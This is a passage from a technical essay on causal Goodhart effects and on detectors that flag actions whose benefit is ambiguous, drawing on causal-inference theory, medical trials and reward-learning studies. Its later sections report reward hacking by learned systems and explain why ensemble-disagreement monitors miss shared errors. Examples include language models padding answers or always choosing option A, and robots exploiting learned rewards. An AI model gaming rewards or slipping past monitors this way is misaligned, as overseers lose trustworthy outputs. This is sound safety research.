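An obvious remedy is to measure motivation as well. Suppose the school does so and finds that app time and knowledge are unrelated among students with the same motivation. This rules out a direct effect of app time on knowledge, but three structures still fit:

- Motivation drives both app time and knowledge (P ← M → G).
- Using the app motivates students, and motivated students learn more (P → M → G).
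- Knowledge motivates students, and motivated students use the app more (G → M → P).

With links of 0.894, all three cases produce the same correlations among the three variables. But if using the app motivates students, the lock raises average knowledge to 0.894 × 0.894 × 2 = 1.6, while in the other two cases average knowledge stays at 0. So even with the extra measurement, the system can't determine whether the lock would raise knowledge.

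Statisticians call such structures Markov equivalent. They draw a causal structure as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A graph implies that some variables are independent of others once certain variables are held fixed, and two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply exactly the same independencies. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) restates Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl's result that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. In a v-structure, two variables with no direct link between them both have arrows into a third, as in X → Z ← Y.

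In a v-structure, X → Z ← Y, the two causes are independent overall but become related among cases with the same value of Z, like the battery and the starter. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that no chain or fork can produce this pattern, so observational data can reveal the direction of these arrows.

A well-chosen extra variable can therefore help the app system. Suppose some schools hand out tablets at random, having a tablet correlates at 0.4 with app time, and tablets affect knowledge only through the app, if at all. The correlation between tablets and knowledge will be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if app use teaches, and 0 if knowledge encourages use or motivation drives both. The system can then predict the effect of the lock without having set anyone's app time itself. But this requires someone to know how the schools allocated the tablets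 and that tablets have no other effect on learning, and a table of correlations contains neither fact.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Markov equivalence concerns independencies, and a cleverer method might use other features of the data. But the causal hierarchy theorem shows that even complete knowledge of the observational distribution is not enough by itself. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) separates causal questions into three layers, which are seeing (what one variable indicates about another), doing (what would happen after an intervention) and imagining (what would have happened if someone had acted differently in a past case).

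The theorem is about structural causal models, which consist of an equation for each measured variable and a probability distribution over unmeasured background factors. Such a model determines the answers to questions in all three layers. By the theorem, the layers almost never collapse, meaning that the answers in one layer almost never determine all the answers in the layer above. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Bareinboim and colleagues also show that the step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, since for every model there is another that matches it on all observations but differs from it about some intervention.

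Their construction gives a rival model whenever the variables are related at all. In the rival, one hidden factor determines every variable, and no measured variable affects any other. Both models generate the same data. So whatever correlation a system finds between a proxy and a goal, some causal hypothesis fits the data perfectly and implies that raising the proxy would not advance the goal.

An intervention can also do harm that doesn't show up in observational data. In one of their examples, a drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and hurts everyone else. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with hypertension. About 74% of the patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. A planner using the observed figures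 would conclude that giving the drug to everyone serves both "prescribe more" and "save more patients", so it would not raise a flag.

Bareinboim and colleagues also describe the reverse case, a treatment that has no correlation with recovery in the data even though giving it to every patient would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. In a second model that produces the same data, the treatment has no effect. A system that relies on correlations would overlook this treatment even if it worked. That would be a missed opportunity rather than a Goodhart effect, but it has the same cause.

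### How wrong a forecast must be

Khanzadeh and colleagues measure a learner's error as the share of permitted interventions whose result it predicts wrongly. They show that if the learner relies only on observations, its worst-case error is at least half the largest disagreement between causal models that fit the data. Suppose two such models disagree about 40% of interventions. On each of those, the learner's prediction can match at most one model, so its errors under the two models must add up to at least 40%, and under at least one of them it must be wrong about at least 20% of interventions. Collecting more of the same data doesn't reduce this bound if the situations that would distinguish the models never arise without an intervention.

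The same reasoning applies to the lock. The forecast that minimises the worst-case error is 0.8, halfway between 1.6 and 0, and it is wrong by 0.8 whichever structure is true.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also demonstrated the gap with image classifiers. They trained neural networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits, in which ink hue tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from the correct, shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as labels based only on hue would have. Ordinary testing could not have revealed this, because the held-out images had the same link between hue and size as the training images.

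*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the missing information in bits. It constructs a family of causal systems with n variables in which a fixed-length description covers everything one could observe, but describing the effects of all interventions takes a number of bits proportional to n². The missing information therefore grows roughly as n², even with infinite observational data. This is a worst case constructed for the proof, and the gap may be smaller in real systems. Still, the result means that training a system to predict its observations well does not necessarily teach it to predict the effects of actions.

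### Learners that ignore causal structure

In their work on Goodhart's law, Majka and colleagues find that if a model learns from data with a causal structure but ignores that structure, the proxy it optimises diverges from the true goal. Their formalism includes the goal, the proxy, the variables the model learns from and, where needed, hidden variables. It distinguishes three causal relationships: the familiar shared cause, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Their result concerns misalignment rather than its detection, but it also applies to a detector that takes its forecasts from the same model, because whatever the model has missed about the link between the proxy and the goal will also be missing from the detector's comparison of goals.

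Reinforcement learning agents collect interventional data by acting and observing the results, but correlations can still mislead them. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, tested standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms on a simple problem containing a variable that correlated with success but didn't reliably cause it. The correlation misled an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen under a different strategy from the one it is learning, but not an on-policy algorithm, which learns from its own current behaviour. One small example can't show how common this failure is. Theorists have proved that agents able to cope with enough changes to their environment must have learned a causal model, but an agent that has met few such changes may not have one.

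### Assumptions that break the tie

A system that considered every possible causal structure would flag almost every action it hadn't already tested, because some hypothesis on which the action is useless always fits the data. To avoid this, it has to rule some structures out. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) identifies intervening and adding assumptions as two common ways to do this when there are only two variables. An experiment that locked the phones of randomly chosen students would show whether the lock helps them learn. Making assumptions takes less work than running an experiment, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out causal inference for people willing to make some.

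The most useful assumption is often a partial causal diagram. In the drug example, suppose the system is told that doctors prescribe based only on hypertension and chance. It can then analyze patients with and without hypertension separately. Among patients who took the drug, everyone with hypertension survived, but only 1.6% of those without it did. About 24% of the population has hypertension, so giving everyone the drug would save 0.2375 × 100% + 0.7625 × 1.6%, or about 25%. This estimate is correct and requires only observational data and one fact about how doctors prescribe. Under this forecast, "prescribe more" and "save more patients" conflict, so the system raises a flag.

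Other assumptions concern the shape of the data. If the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent noise, the direction is identifiable as long as the variables are not normally distributed. Suppose app time is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and knowledge equals app time plus luck, which is also spread evenly between −1 and 1. At every level of app time, knowledge varies over a range of the same width. If knowledge were the cause, app time would also have to vary over a range of the same width at every level of knowledge. But a student with the maximum knowledge of 2 must have had app time of exactly 1, while a student with knowledge of 0 could have had any amount, so knowledge can't be the cause. With normal distributions, both directions fit equally well, which is why the original example could not be resolved. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete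 Variables* notes that later work extended the method to most nonlinear relationships, even with normal noise.

Another option for normal variables is to assume that every variable's noise has the same variance. An effect then varies more than its cause, because it has variation from the cause plus its own noise. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* mentions this as a case where Markov equivalent graphs can be distinguished. However, the assumption depends on the units. Recording app time in minutes instead of hours multiplies its variance by 3,600, which could reverse the conclusion about which variable is the cause.

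Methods based on the shape of the data have had limited success. Mooij and colleagues tested several on 100 real pairs of variables with a known causal direction, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods was right 63% of the time, give or take 10 percentage points, compared with 50% for guessing. They simplified the task by assuming that there was no shared cause, feedback or selection, and they did not claim that their methods could distinguish a direct cause from a shared one. That distinction often matters most for a Goodhart detector. For example, the number of storks in a country correlates with the number of human births, probably because larger countries have more of both. We rule out births producing storks from background knowledge, not from a statistical test.

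Hidden shared causes can make these methods fail completely. *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2019) gives an example that works for any distribution. In the app's case, suppose app time is the sum of motivation and free time, P = M + F, and knowledge is motivation plus luck, G = M + L. The app then teaches nothing. But since M = P − F, the equation G = P − F + L gives exactly the same values. In this second model, each extra unit of app time raises knowledge by one unit, and each extra unit of free time lowers it by one. If nobody has recorded motivation or free time, no amount of data on app time and knowledge can distinguish an app that teaches nothing from one that teaches a great deal.

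Garrabrant's advice was to infer the causal structure before pushing on a proxy. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim doubts that anyone can do this well, since people still get causality wrong in relatively simple policy systems. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) extend the causal hierarchy theorem to infinitely many variables and conclude that assumptions strong enough to license causal inference are "statistically unverifiable". Their main proof concerns the step from experiments to questions about what would have happened otherwise, but a detector faces a similar difficulty in going from observations to the effects of actions. Suppose the app system wrongly assumes that app time and knowledge have no hidden shared cause, and then concludes that app time causes knowledge. The true structure is no longer on its list, so it locks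 the phones without flagging any ambiguity, just as the lunch system served plastic when "real food" was missing from its list.

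## How much causal knowledge does the detector need?

People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give this example of a causal Goodhart effect in MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, a chapter of their *Embedded Agency* series. They write that the only way to avoid such mistakes "is to get counterfactuals right", which means correctly predicting what would happen if the agent took each available action. They add that even the right theory of counterfactuals might not be enough, because Bayesian learning guarantees little about choosing actions well unless realizability holds.

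Demski and Garrabrant describe the causal knowledge a system needs to act well. A detector needs less, since it only has to recognise that an action might fail. If it needed all of that knowledge, it would be pointless, because a system that can already forecast every action correctly has no reason to stop and ask.

### One structure that predicts the failure

Suppose the system keeps a list of causal hypotheses and uses each one to forecast the result of a planned action. It acts if every forecast justifies the action, drops the plan if none does, and flags it if only some do. To avoid a harmful action, the system needs at least one hypothesis on the list that predicts the harm, but that hypothesis doesn't have to be true.

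In the study app example, suppose motivation drives both app time and knowledge, but the designers never thought of it. Their list of hypotheses contains only "app use teaches" and "knowledge encourages use", and both are false. Still, the first predicts a gain of 1.6 from locking students' phones, and the second predicts 0. The lock is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 0.5, so the system correctly flags it.

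This protection may not last. Suppose the school tutors some students, and their knowledge rises but their app time doesn't. That result contradicts "knowledge encourages use", so the system removes that hypothesis from the list. Only "app use teaches" remains, and the system locks the phones without raising a flag. The new evidence was accurate, but it eliminated the false hypothesis that happened to trigger the right warning. A list without the truth can produce a good first warning, but realizability matters again once the system starts eliminating hypotheses.

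The system also doesn't have to work out which structure is correct. Five variables can form 29,281 different directed acyclic graphs, and ten can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. For a single decision, the system only needs to know whether each structure's forecast justifies the action. If the forecast gain is 0.9 under one structure and 1.6 under another, both forecasts justify the lock, so the system doesn't need to ask about the difference.

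Two causal structures can predict the same result for one action and different results for another. The system has no reason to choose between "knowledge encourages use" and "motivation drives both" when it evaluates the lock. But if the school plans a talk that will motivate students, only "motivation drives both" implies that they will learn more. The system therefore has to repeat the comparison for each new plan, and it can't permanently merge two structures because they made the same prediction about one plan.

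### Representing the system's own action

Even with the correct causal structure, a system will forecast badly if it treats its own action as an observation. It also needs to represent which variable the action sets. A lock increases the time students actually spend on the app, while editing the usage log increases only the recorded time. If using the app helps students learn, only the lock will improve learning. A system with one variable for both kinds of time can't distinguish the two plans, even if it correctly models the effect of app use on learning.

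Some actions change causal relationships. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* describes a "transfer failure", in which the agent learned the right causal structure but that structure has changed by the time it intervenes. A detector that considers only explanations of how the world has worked so far may miss this failure.

To put made-up numbers on the windmill example, suppose every windmill in the records stands alone and produces 100 units of energy a year. One hypothesis is that windmills don't affect each other, and another is that each windmill reduces the output of every other windmill in the same valley by one unit. Both fit the records perfectly and predict 100 units from a single new windmill. For a valley with 40 windmills, the first predicts 4,000 units and the second predicts 40 × (100 − 39) = 2,440. If the project needs 3,000 units to pay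 for itself, the system should flag the project. But the system could never get the second hypothesis from the records alone, so someone who knows about wind has to add it.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that can track such possibilities. It represents each change in the environment as an intervention on a causal model and maintains probabilities for the current state and for which changes have occurred. The value of the best plan over a fixed number of steps remains a piecewise linear, convex function of these probabilities, so a standard family of planning methods still works. This planner averages over the possibilities, but a detector could use the same model to check whether they imply different results, though it would miss any change that the model leaves out.

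### What robust agents must have learned

Perhaps nobody has to supply a list, because a capable agent will pick up the causal knowledge during training. Richens and Everitt (2024) give the best-known theoretical support for this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that observes some variables and makes one decision, with a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Before the agent decides, the environment shifts. For example, someone might fix a variable at one value or add one to all its values. The agent knows what the shift is and has to choose well without retraining.

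The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt prove that if δ is zero for every shift of this kind and every random mixture of them, then the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of everything that influences its utility. If δ is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. The exceptions require finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

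*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) illustrates the reconstruction with an example. An agent earns a point for correctly guessing A, which is either 0 or 1. An observer wants to know whether another variable, B, affects A. The observer doesn't know that A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0 and 0.1 when B is 1.

The observer tells the agent that B will be set to 0 with probability q, and that otherwise A will be set to 1. The probability that A is 0 is then 0.7q, so the agent should guess 0 only if 0.7q is more than 0.5. The observer varies q, finds that the agent switches its guess at q = 5/7, and calculates that the probability of A being 0 when B is set to 0 is 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7. A similar test with B set to 1 gives 0.1. Because the two probabilities differ, B must affect A. The general proof repeats this kind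 of test for variables further and further upstream of the utility.

The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise the agent could always make the same choice and learn nothing. It also assumes that the shifts cover every environment variable and that the task is "unmediated", meaning the decision can't affect the utility by changing the environment. The study app violates the last assumption if students learn from using it, because the lock would then work by changing how much time they spend on the app.

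*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change the environment. In the workshop version, the method requires the observer to already know the action's direct effects and whatever else influences the variables it directly affects. For the study app, the observer would have to know what else determines app time, and so would already know whether knowledge encourages use.

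*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a forum post, objects that the agent receives each shift as a direct input from outside its environment. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this objection. Adapting to an unknown shift is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption of direct input and studies agents that observe only their own history. Any such agent has to store what it learns about its environment in memory.

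For ambiguity detection, the more serious limitation is that the theorem applies only to agents that already cope with shifts. It implies that an agent without the right causal model will do badly under some shift, but not that the agent will predict this. An agent could also be completely confident in a single causal model and never consider another. According to the forum post, the result is also about behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but the agent may not contain a separate model that it consults, so a detector inside the agent may have nothing to inspect.

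Related results suggest how partial an agent's knowledge can be. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue goals with up to n steps in a fully observed environment. If p is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, an observer can recover p from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

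where δ is now the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For a perfect agent with 51-step goals, the bound is 0.1 when p is 0.5. When p is 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. So the result leaves room for an agent that performs perfectly on these goals but treats a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible. If an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices reveal nothing useful about these probabilities.

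*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) likewise finds that a policy optimal for just one reward function doesn't contain full information about the environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent isn't reliably competent, a false model of the world can explain its behaviour as well as the true one. A detector would be most useful in those areas.

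### Learning from one's own actions

An agent that learns by acting may not need an explicit causal model. If the app system had locked thousands of randomly chosen phones and recorded the results, it could learn that locks don't increase knowledge, even without representing why. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, gives three conditions under which ordinary prediction gives the same answer as a causal model. The agent has to take its own action and the full state of the environment into account, nothing unobserved can influence both the action and the outcome, and the records have to cover the relevant actions and states.

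Madapathi tested what causal structure adds in seven simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables. Each model trained on 10,000 steps, about half of which included an intervention that set one randomly chosen variable. A planner then used the model to simulate six possible actions over three steps, rejected any that looked unsafe, and deferred if none were left. Madapathi scored safety violations on a scale where 0 matched a planner with the true equations and 1 matched a planner that assumed its actions changed nothing.

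In the 10-variable systems, a model with a separate mechanism for each observed variable scored 0.25 and the best model without causal structure scored 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer when the planner had to set two variables at once, which had never happened in training. The scores were 0.18 with causal structure and 0.28 without it. In the 20-variable systems, with one variable set at a time, they were 0.41 with it and 0.53 without. So the objection is mostly right about familiar actions in small systems, but causal structure helps more with new combinations and larger systems.

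Causal structure could also make results worse. When the model had to learn its own internal variables, its score in the 10-variable systems rose to 0.68, worse than any unstructured model's score. An action meant to set one observed variable was setting an internal variable that didn't correspond to it. Even a model with the correct causal graph scored 0.24, because it still had to estimate the mechanisms from noisy data. The simulations also suited the causal model, since they were built from the same kind of equations. The planner could defer, but it did so when every action looked unsafe, not when several plausible models disagreed.

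### The dog and the barometer

The condition that an agent must take its own actions into account is easy to violate. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a door that determines both whether a light is on and whether the agent gets a reward. An agent that ignores causal structure is likely to infer that the light causes the reward and act as though it could control the light.

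Ashton built a small experiment around this kind of mistake. A dog must decide whether to wear a coat on a walk. The weather during the walk depends on air pressure. High pressure brings sun 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The dog can't observe the pressure directly, but it can see the current weather and a barometer that is right 90% of the time. It can leave with or without its coat, wait, or press a button that makes the barometer read "high" without affecting the pressure. It earns 8 points for going without a coat in the sun and 4 for wearing one in the rain, and loses 8 if it chooses wrongly. It also loses 1 point for waiting or pressing the button.

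Ashton trained two standard algorithms on this problem, ten times each. DQN, the off-policy algorithm, trained for 100,000 episodes per run, and A2C, the on-policy algorithm, trained for 20,000. Ashton then tested the learned strategies over 10,000 episodes, both with pressure that changed at random and with pressure that had a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next.

| Algorithm | Mean reward, random pressure | Runs that learned to press | Mean reward, persistent pressure | Runs that learned to press |
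|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C (on-policy) | 4.15 | 0 of 10 | 3.58 | 0 of 10 |
| DQN (off-policy) | 2.05 | 10 of 10 | 0.87 | 10 of 10 |

The random-pressure results are easy to check by hand. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so going out without a coat earns 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 points on average. After a press, the reading carries no information, so the chance of sun is 50% and the average is 0. DQN's dog goes straight out if the first reading is high and otherwise presses the button, so it averages (5.12 − 1) ÷ 2 = 2.06. A2C's dog waits for a genuine high reading, which takes one extra period on average, so it earns 5.12 − 1 = 4.12.

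When DQN could observe the pressure, it found the best strategy in all ten runs. Ashton's explanation for its failure is that DQN learns from stored experiences that don't include the previous action. Genuine high readings and readings produced by the button look identical in those experiences, so DQN gives the button some of the credit for the sunny walks that followed genuine readings. If this is right, recording whether the dog had just pressed the button might have been enough to prevent the mistake.

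Ashton was surprised that A2C succeeded, since it had the same incomplete information. He suggested this was because it learns only from the strategy it is currently following (on-policy learning), but he didn't test either explanation. The experiment covers one toy problem with default settings, so it doesn't establish that on-policy learning is generally safe. A2C also gave no warning. It learned not to press the button by trial and error, which wouldn't be acceptable for an action that can't be undone.

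### Is causal inference too hard?

Manheim's doubts about inferring causal structure are partly about computation and data. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, he argued that the problem is NP-hard and that even randomised trials don't reveal the structure well unless they test every combination of factors. Ten factors that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. He concluded that the heavy demands for computation and data are inherent to the problem, and that building AI won't change them. He also expected attempts to limit an AI's impact to fail, because the system would estimate its impact with the same mistaken causal model it used to choose the action.

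One commenter asked in what sense the problem was NP-hard. Almost any real-world task can contain a hard computational problem somewhere, and calculating probabilities in a known causal network can be hard too. Manheim, who evidently wrote the reply, cited a paper on decisions with unclear causality and acknowledged that computational complexity was not his area. NP-hardness also describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that the problems an AI system meets in practice will be intractable.

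The objection is weaker against a detector than against a system that must find the true structure. With 100 candidate structures and one planned action, a detector needs 100 forecasts, though each may be slow in a large network. If there isn't enough data to choose between the candidates, the detector keeps them all and flags more often. That makes the system less useful, but it is safer than choosing the wrong structure. The difficulty Manheim describes still applies to drawing up the list of candidates, because the detector will miss any problem that none of them predicts.

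Another commenter suggested two ways to use human knowledge. The AI could learn people's causal models and check whether a plan violates their assumptions, or it could explain how its plan will raise the proxy. Suppose the goal is happiness and the proxy is the score on an online questionnaire. If the AI explains that it will raise the score by hacking the questionnaire, a person can reject the plan without understanding how the hack works. The reply was that these methods require people to understand the domain, which they often don't. A person's causal model could still be a useful addition to the detector's list, since it only has to predict the failure in question.

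### HDL cholesterol and heart disease

Causal knowledge sometimes comes from variation that nobody arranged. Doctors long called HDL cholesterol "good cholesterol" because people with more of it have less heart disease. *Major Lipids, Apolipoproteins, and Risk of Vascular Disease* (Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration, 2009) combined data on 302,430 people from 68 long-term studies. The third of people with the lowest HDL had 6.4 cases of coronary heart disease per 1,000 people per year, and the third with the highest had 2.4. After adjustment for other risk factors, each standard deviation of extra HDL was associated with a 22% lower risk.

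These figures fit the hypothesis that HDL protects the heart, but they also fit the hypothesis that HDL is only a marker of something else that protects it. The two hypotheses predict different effects from a drug that raises HDL. Researchers can tell them apart with a method called Mendelian randomization, which works because a child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. People who inherit a variant that raises HDL should otherwise be similar to people who don't, like the schools that received tablets at random in the study app example. The method assumes that the variant affects heart disease only through HDL.

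Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, studied a genetic variant that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats. If HDL were as protective as observational data suggested, carriers should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks. Among 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who hadn't, carriers' odds of a heart attack were 0.99 times those of other people (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). The team also combined 14 common variants that affect HDL and again found no clear benefit, though that estimate was much less precise. Using the same method, they did find that LDL, or "bad", cholesterol raises the risk, so the method can detect a real effect.

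By then, drug companies had already tried raising HDL directly. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported a trial of 15,067 patients. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, and both changes should have made patients better off. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than in the comparison group and the death rate was 58% higher, and the trial ended early.

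Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg, so the trial was not a clean test of HDL. Dalcetrapib, a related drug, allowed a cleaner test because it raised HDL with little effect on LDL or blood pressure. Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome*, gave 15,871 patients either dalcetrapib or a placebo and found no benefit. A detector with "HDL is only a marker" on its list could have flagged both drugs as possibly useless. To flag torcetrapib as possibly harmful, it would also have needed a hypothesis about the drug's other effects, which evidence about HDL alone could not have supplied.

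## How does reliance on a spurious correlation escape notice?

So far, someone has written the detector's list of hypotheses by hand. A modern AI system learns its hypotheses from data, so a designer who wants several hypotheses usually trains several neural networks and checks whether their outputs differ. But the networks can all learn the same spurious correlation, and then their outputs match on the cases the detector should flag.

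### Networks that share a shortcut

Developers often train language models to write answers that get high scores from a reward model, a neural network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. The reward model is in effect a learned goal hypothesis, and it can be wrong. Suppose people prefer informative answers, and these tend to be long. The reward model may learn to give higher scores to longer answers, and the language model can then raise its score by padding. This is a causal Goodhart effect with length as the proxy.

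An ensemble of reward models might catch the problem. If only some of the models reward padding, their scores for a padded answer will differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at Google in *Helping or Herding?*. For each model size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each, for a total of 25 per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on answers like those in the training data, but they diverged on other answers. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time in both dialogue and summarization.

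The ensemble revealed some ambiguity, and using it improved results. When a single reward model picked the best of many candidate summaries, a larger reward model preferred that summary to the baseline 85.3% of the time. Choosing by the average score of five reward models from different pretraining runs raised this to 90%.

But all the models in an ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, and a model trained to write factually accurate summaries left out numbers. One of the team's scoring rules mildly flagged disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation of the models' scores from their mean. When every model makes the same error, the standard deviation is small, so the rule subtracts almost nothing.

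These errors probably had different causes. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so the reward models' error on length could have come from a real correlation in the data. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the data had no such correlation for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates work well near the boundary between good and bad answers but are too low far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same way.

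Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why disagreement can't reveal a shared error. Suppose J models score an answer, and model j's error is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all the models and uⱼ is specific to that one. If these parts are independent, then

- the variance of the average score's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- the expected variance of the scores across models is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

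The second formula doesn't contain c. If Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, the average score of five models has an error variance of 1.02, but the models' disagreement is only 0.08. With 100 models, the error variance is still 1.001.

A more sophisticated analysis of the scores wouldn't help either, because different combinations of true quality and shared error can produce the same scores. If the true quality of each answer were higher by some amount and every model's error on that answer were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding a shared error takes outside evidence or extra assumptions. Outside evidence can also be unreliable. When they compared two judge models from different families, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions.

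Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another to nine language models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so by a standard formula the nine models were worth

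9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On 319 questions all nine gave the same answer, and on about 29 of these the answer was wrong. A detector that flags disagreement would have passed all 29. People often disagree about these questions themselves, so some of the 29 may be debatable, but nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

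Methods that rely on disagreement therefore make the strong assumption that disagreement limits how wrong the reward can be. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states this assumption openly. Its method lowers an action's score when value estimates differ or human ratings vary. A shared shortcut breaks the assumption because the estimates can match while the reward is badly wrong.

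### Data that never separate the proxy from the goal

Networks are especially likely to share a shortcut when nothing in the training data contradicts it. Tien, He and colleagues studied this with three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They knew the true reward for each task, so they could generate 52,326 comparisons between pairs of robot movements, train a reward model on them, and measure how well a robot trained on the learned reward did the real task.

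| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly every example of the feeding task, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front. The examples were therefore ranked in nearly the same order by two different rules, "get the spoon close to the mouth" and "move the spoon as far as possible towards the back of the head". The reward model learned something like the second rule, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head and even behind it.

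The reaching task is closer to a pure causal Goodhart effect. In the training data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, although it did nothing to bring the arm to the target. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input, performance improved drastically. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, where the reward model had misused a relevant variable, the spoon's position.

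Accuracy on new comparisons did little to reveal reliance on a spurious correlation, because those comparisons came from the same source as the training data. In a further test where the preferences contained errors, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced robots that performed worse than those from models with 98.5%.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 math problems into multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A, then trained language models on them by reinforcement learning. Every reward was correct, but no training case separated "solve the problem" from "choose A", because both earned the same rewards. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled.

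The smallest models often learned the shortcut of choosing A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about the same as guessing, compared with 67% when it trained on shuffled answers. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, although they received the same rewards. The training data rewarded both solving the problems and choosing A, and each model's existing tendencies determined which it learned.

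The researchers broke the correlation here by shuffling the answers, whereas in a causal Goodhart effect the system's own action breaks it. But a detector faces the same ambiguity in the training data either way. If it kept both "solve the problem" and "choose A" as candidate rules, it would flag the first problem whose correct answer wasn't A. Ordinary training produces only one model, so there are no candidates to compare.

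Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A. A language model judge found this in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers, while a simpler check for the correct number in the reasoning found it in 19%, so the true rate is uncertain. A monitor that compared reasoning with answers could have detected the mismatch during the test, but it would have found nothing during training, because the correct answer was also A.

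Later training on shuffled answers repaired some models better than others. After 200 steps of this training, two of the three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from other subjects, such as biology and logic. Adding the missing cases later may therefore not remove a shortcut everywhere.

### Manipulated readings that look ordinary

A detector could also check for unusual inputs. The reaching task had some, because the robot's spinning produced speeds far outside those in the training data. Tien and colleagues tried penalizing states unlike the training data, but the robot exploited the penalty as well and performed even worse. They still thought that another version of the penalty might work.

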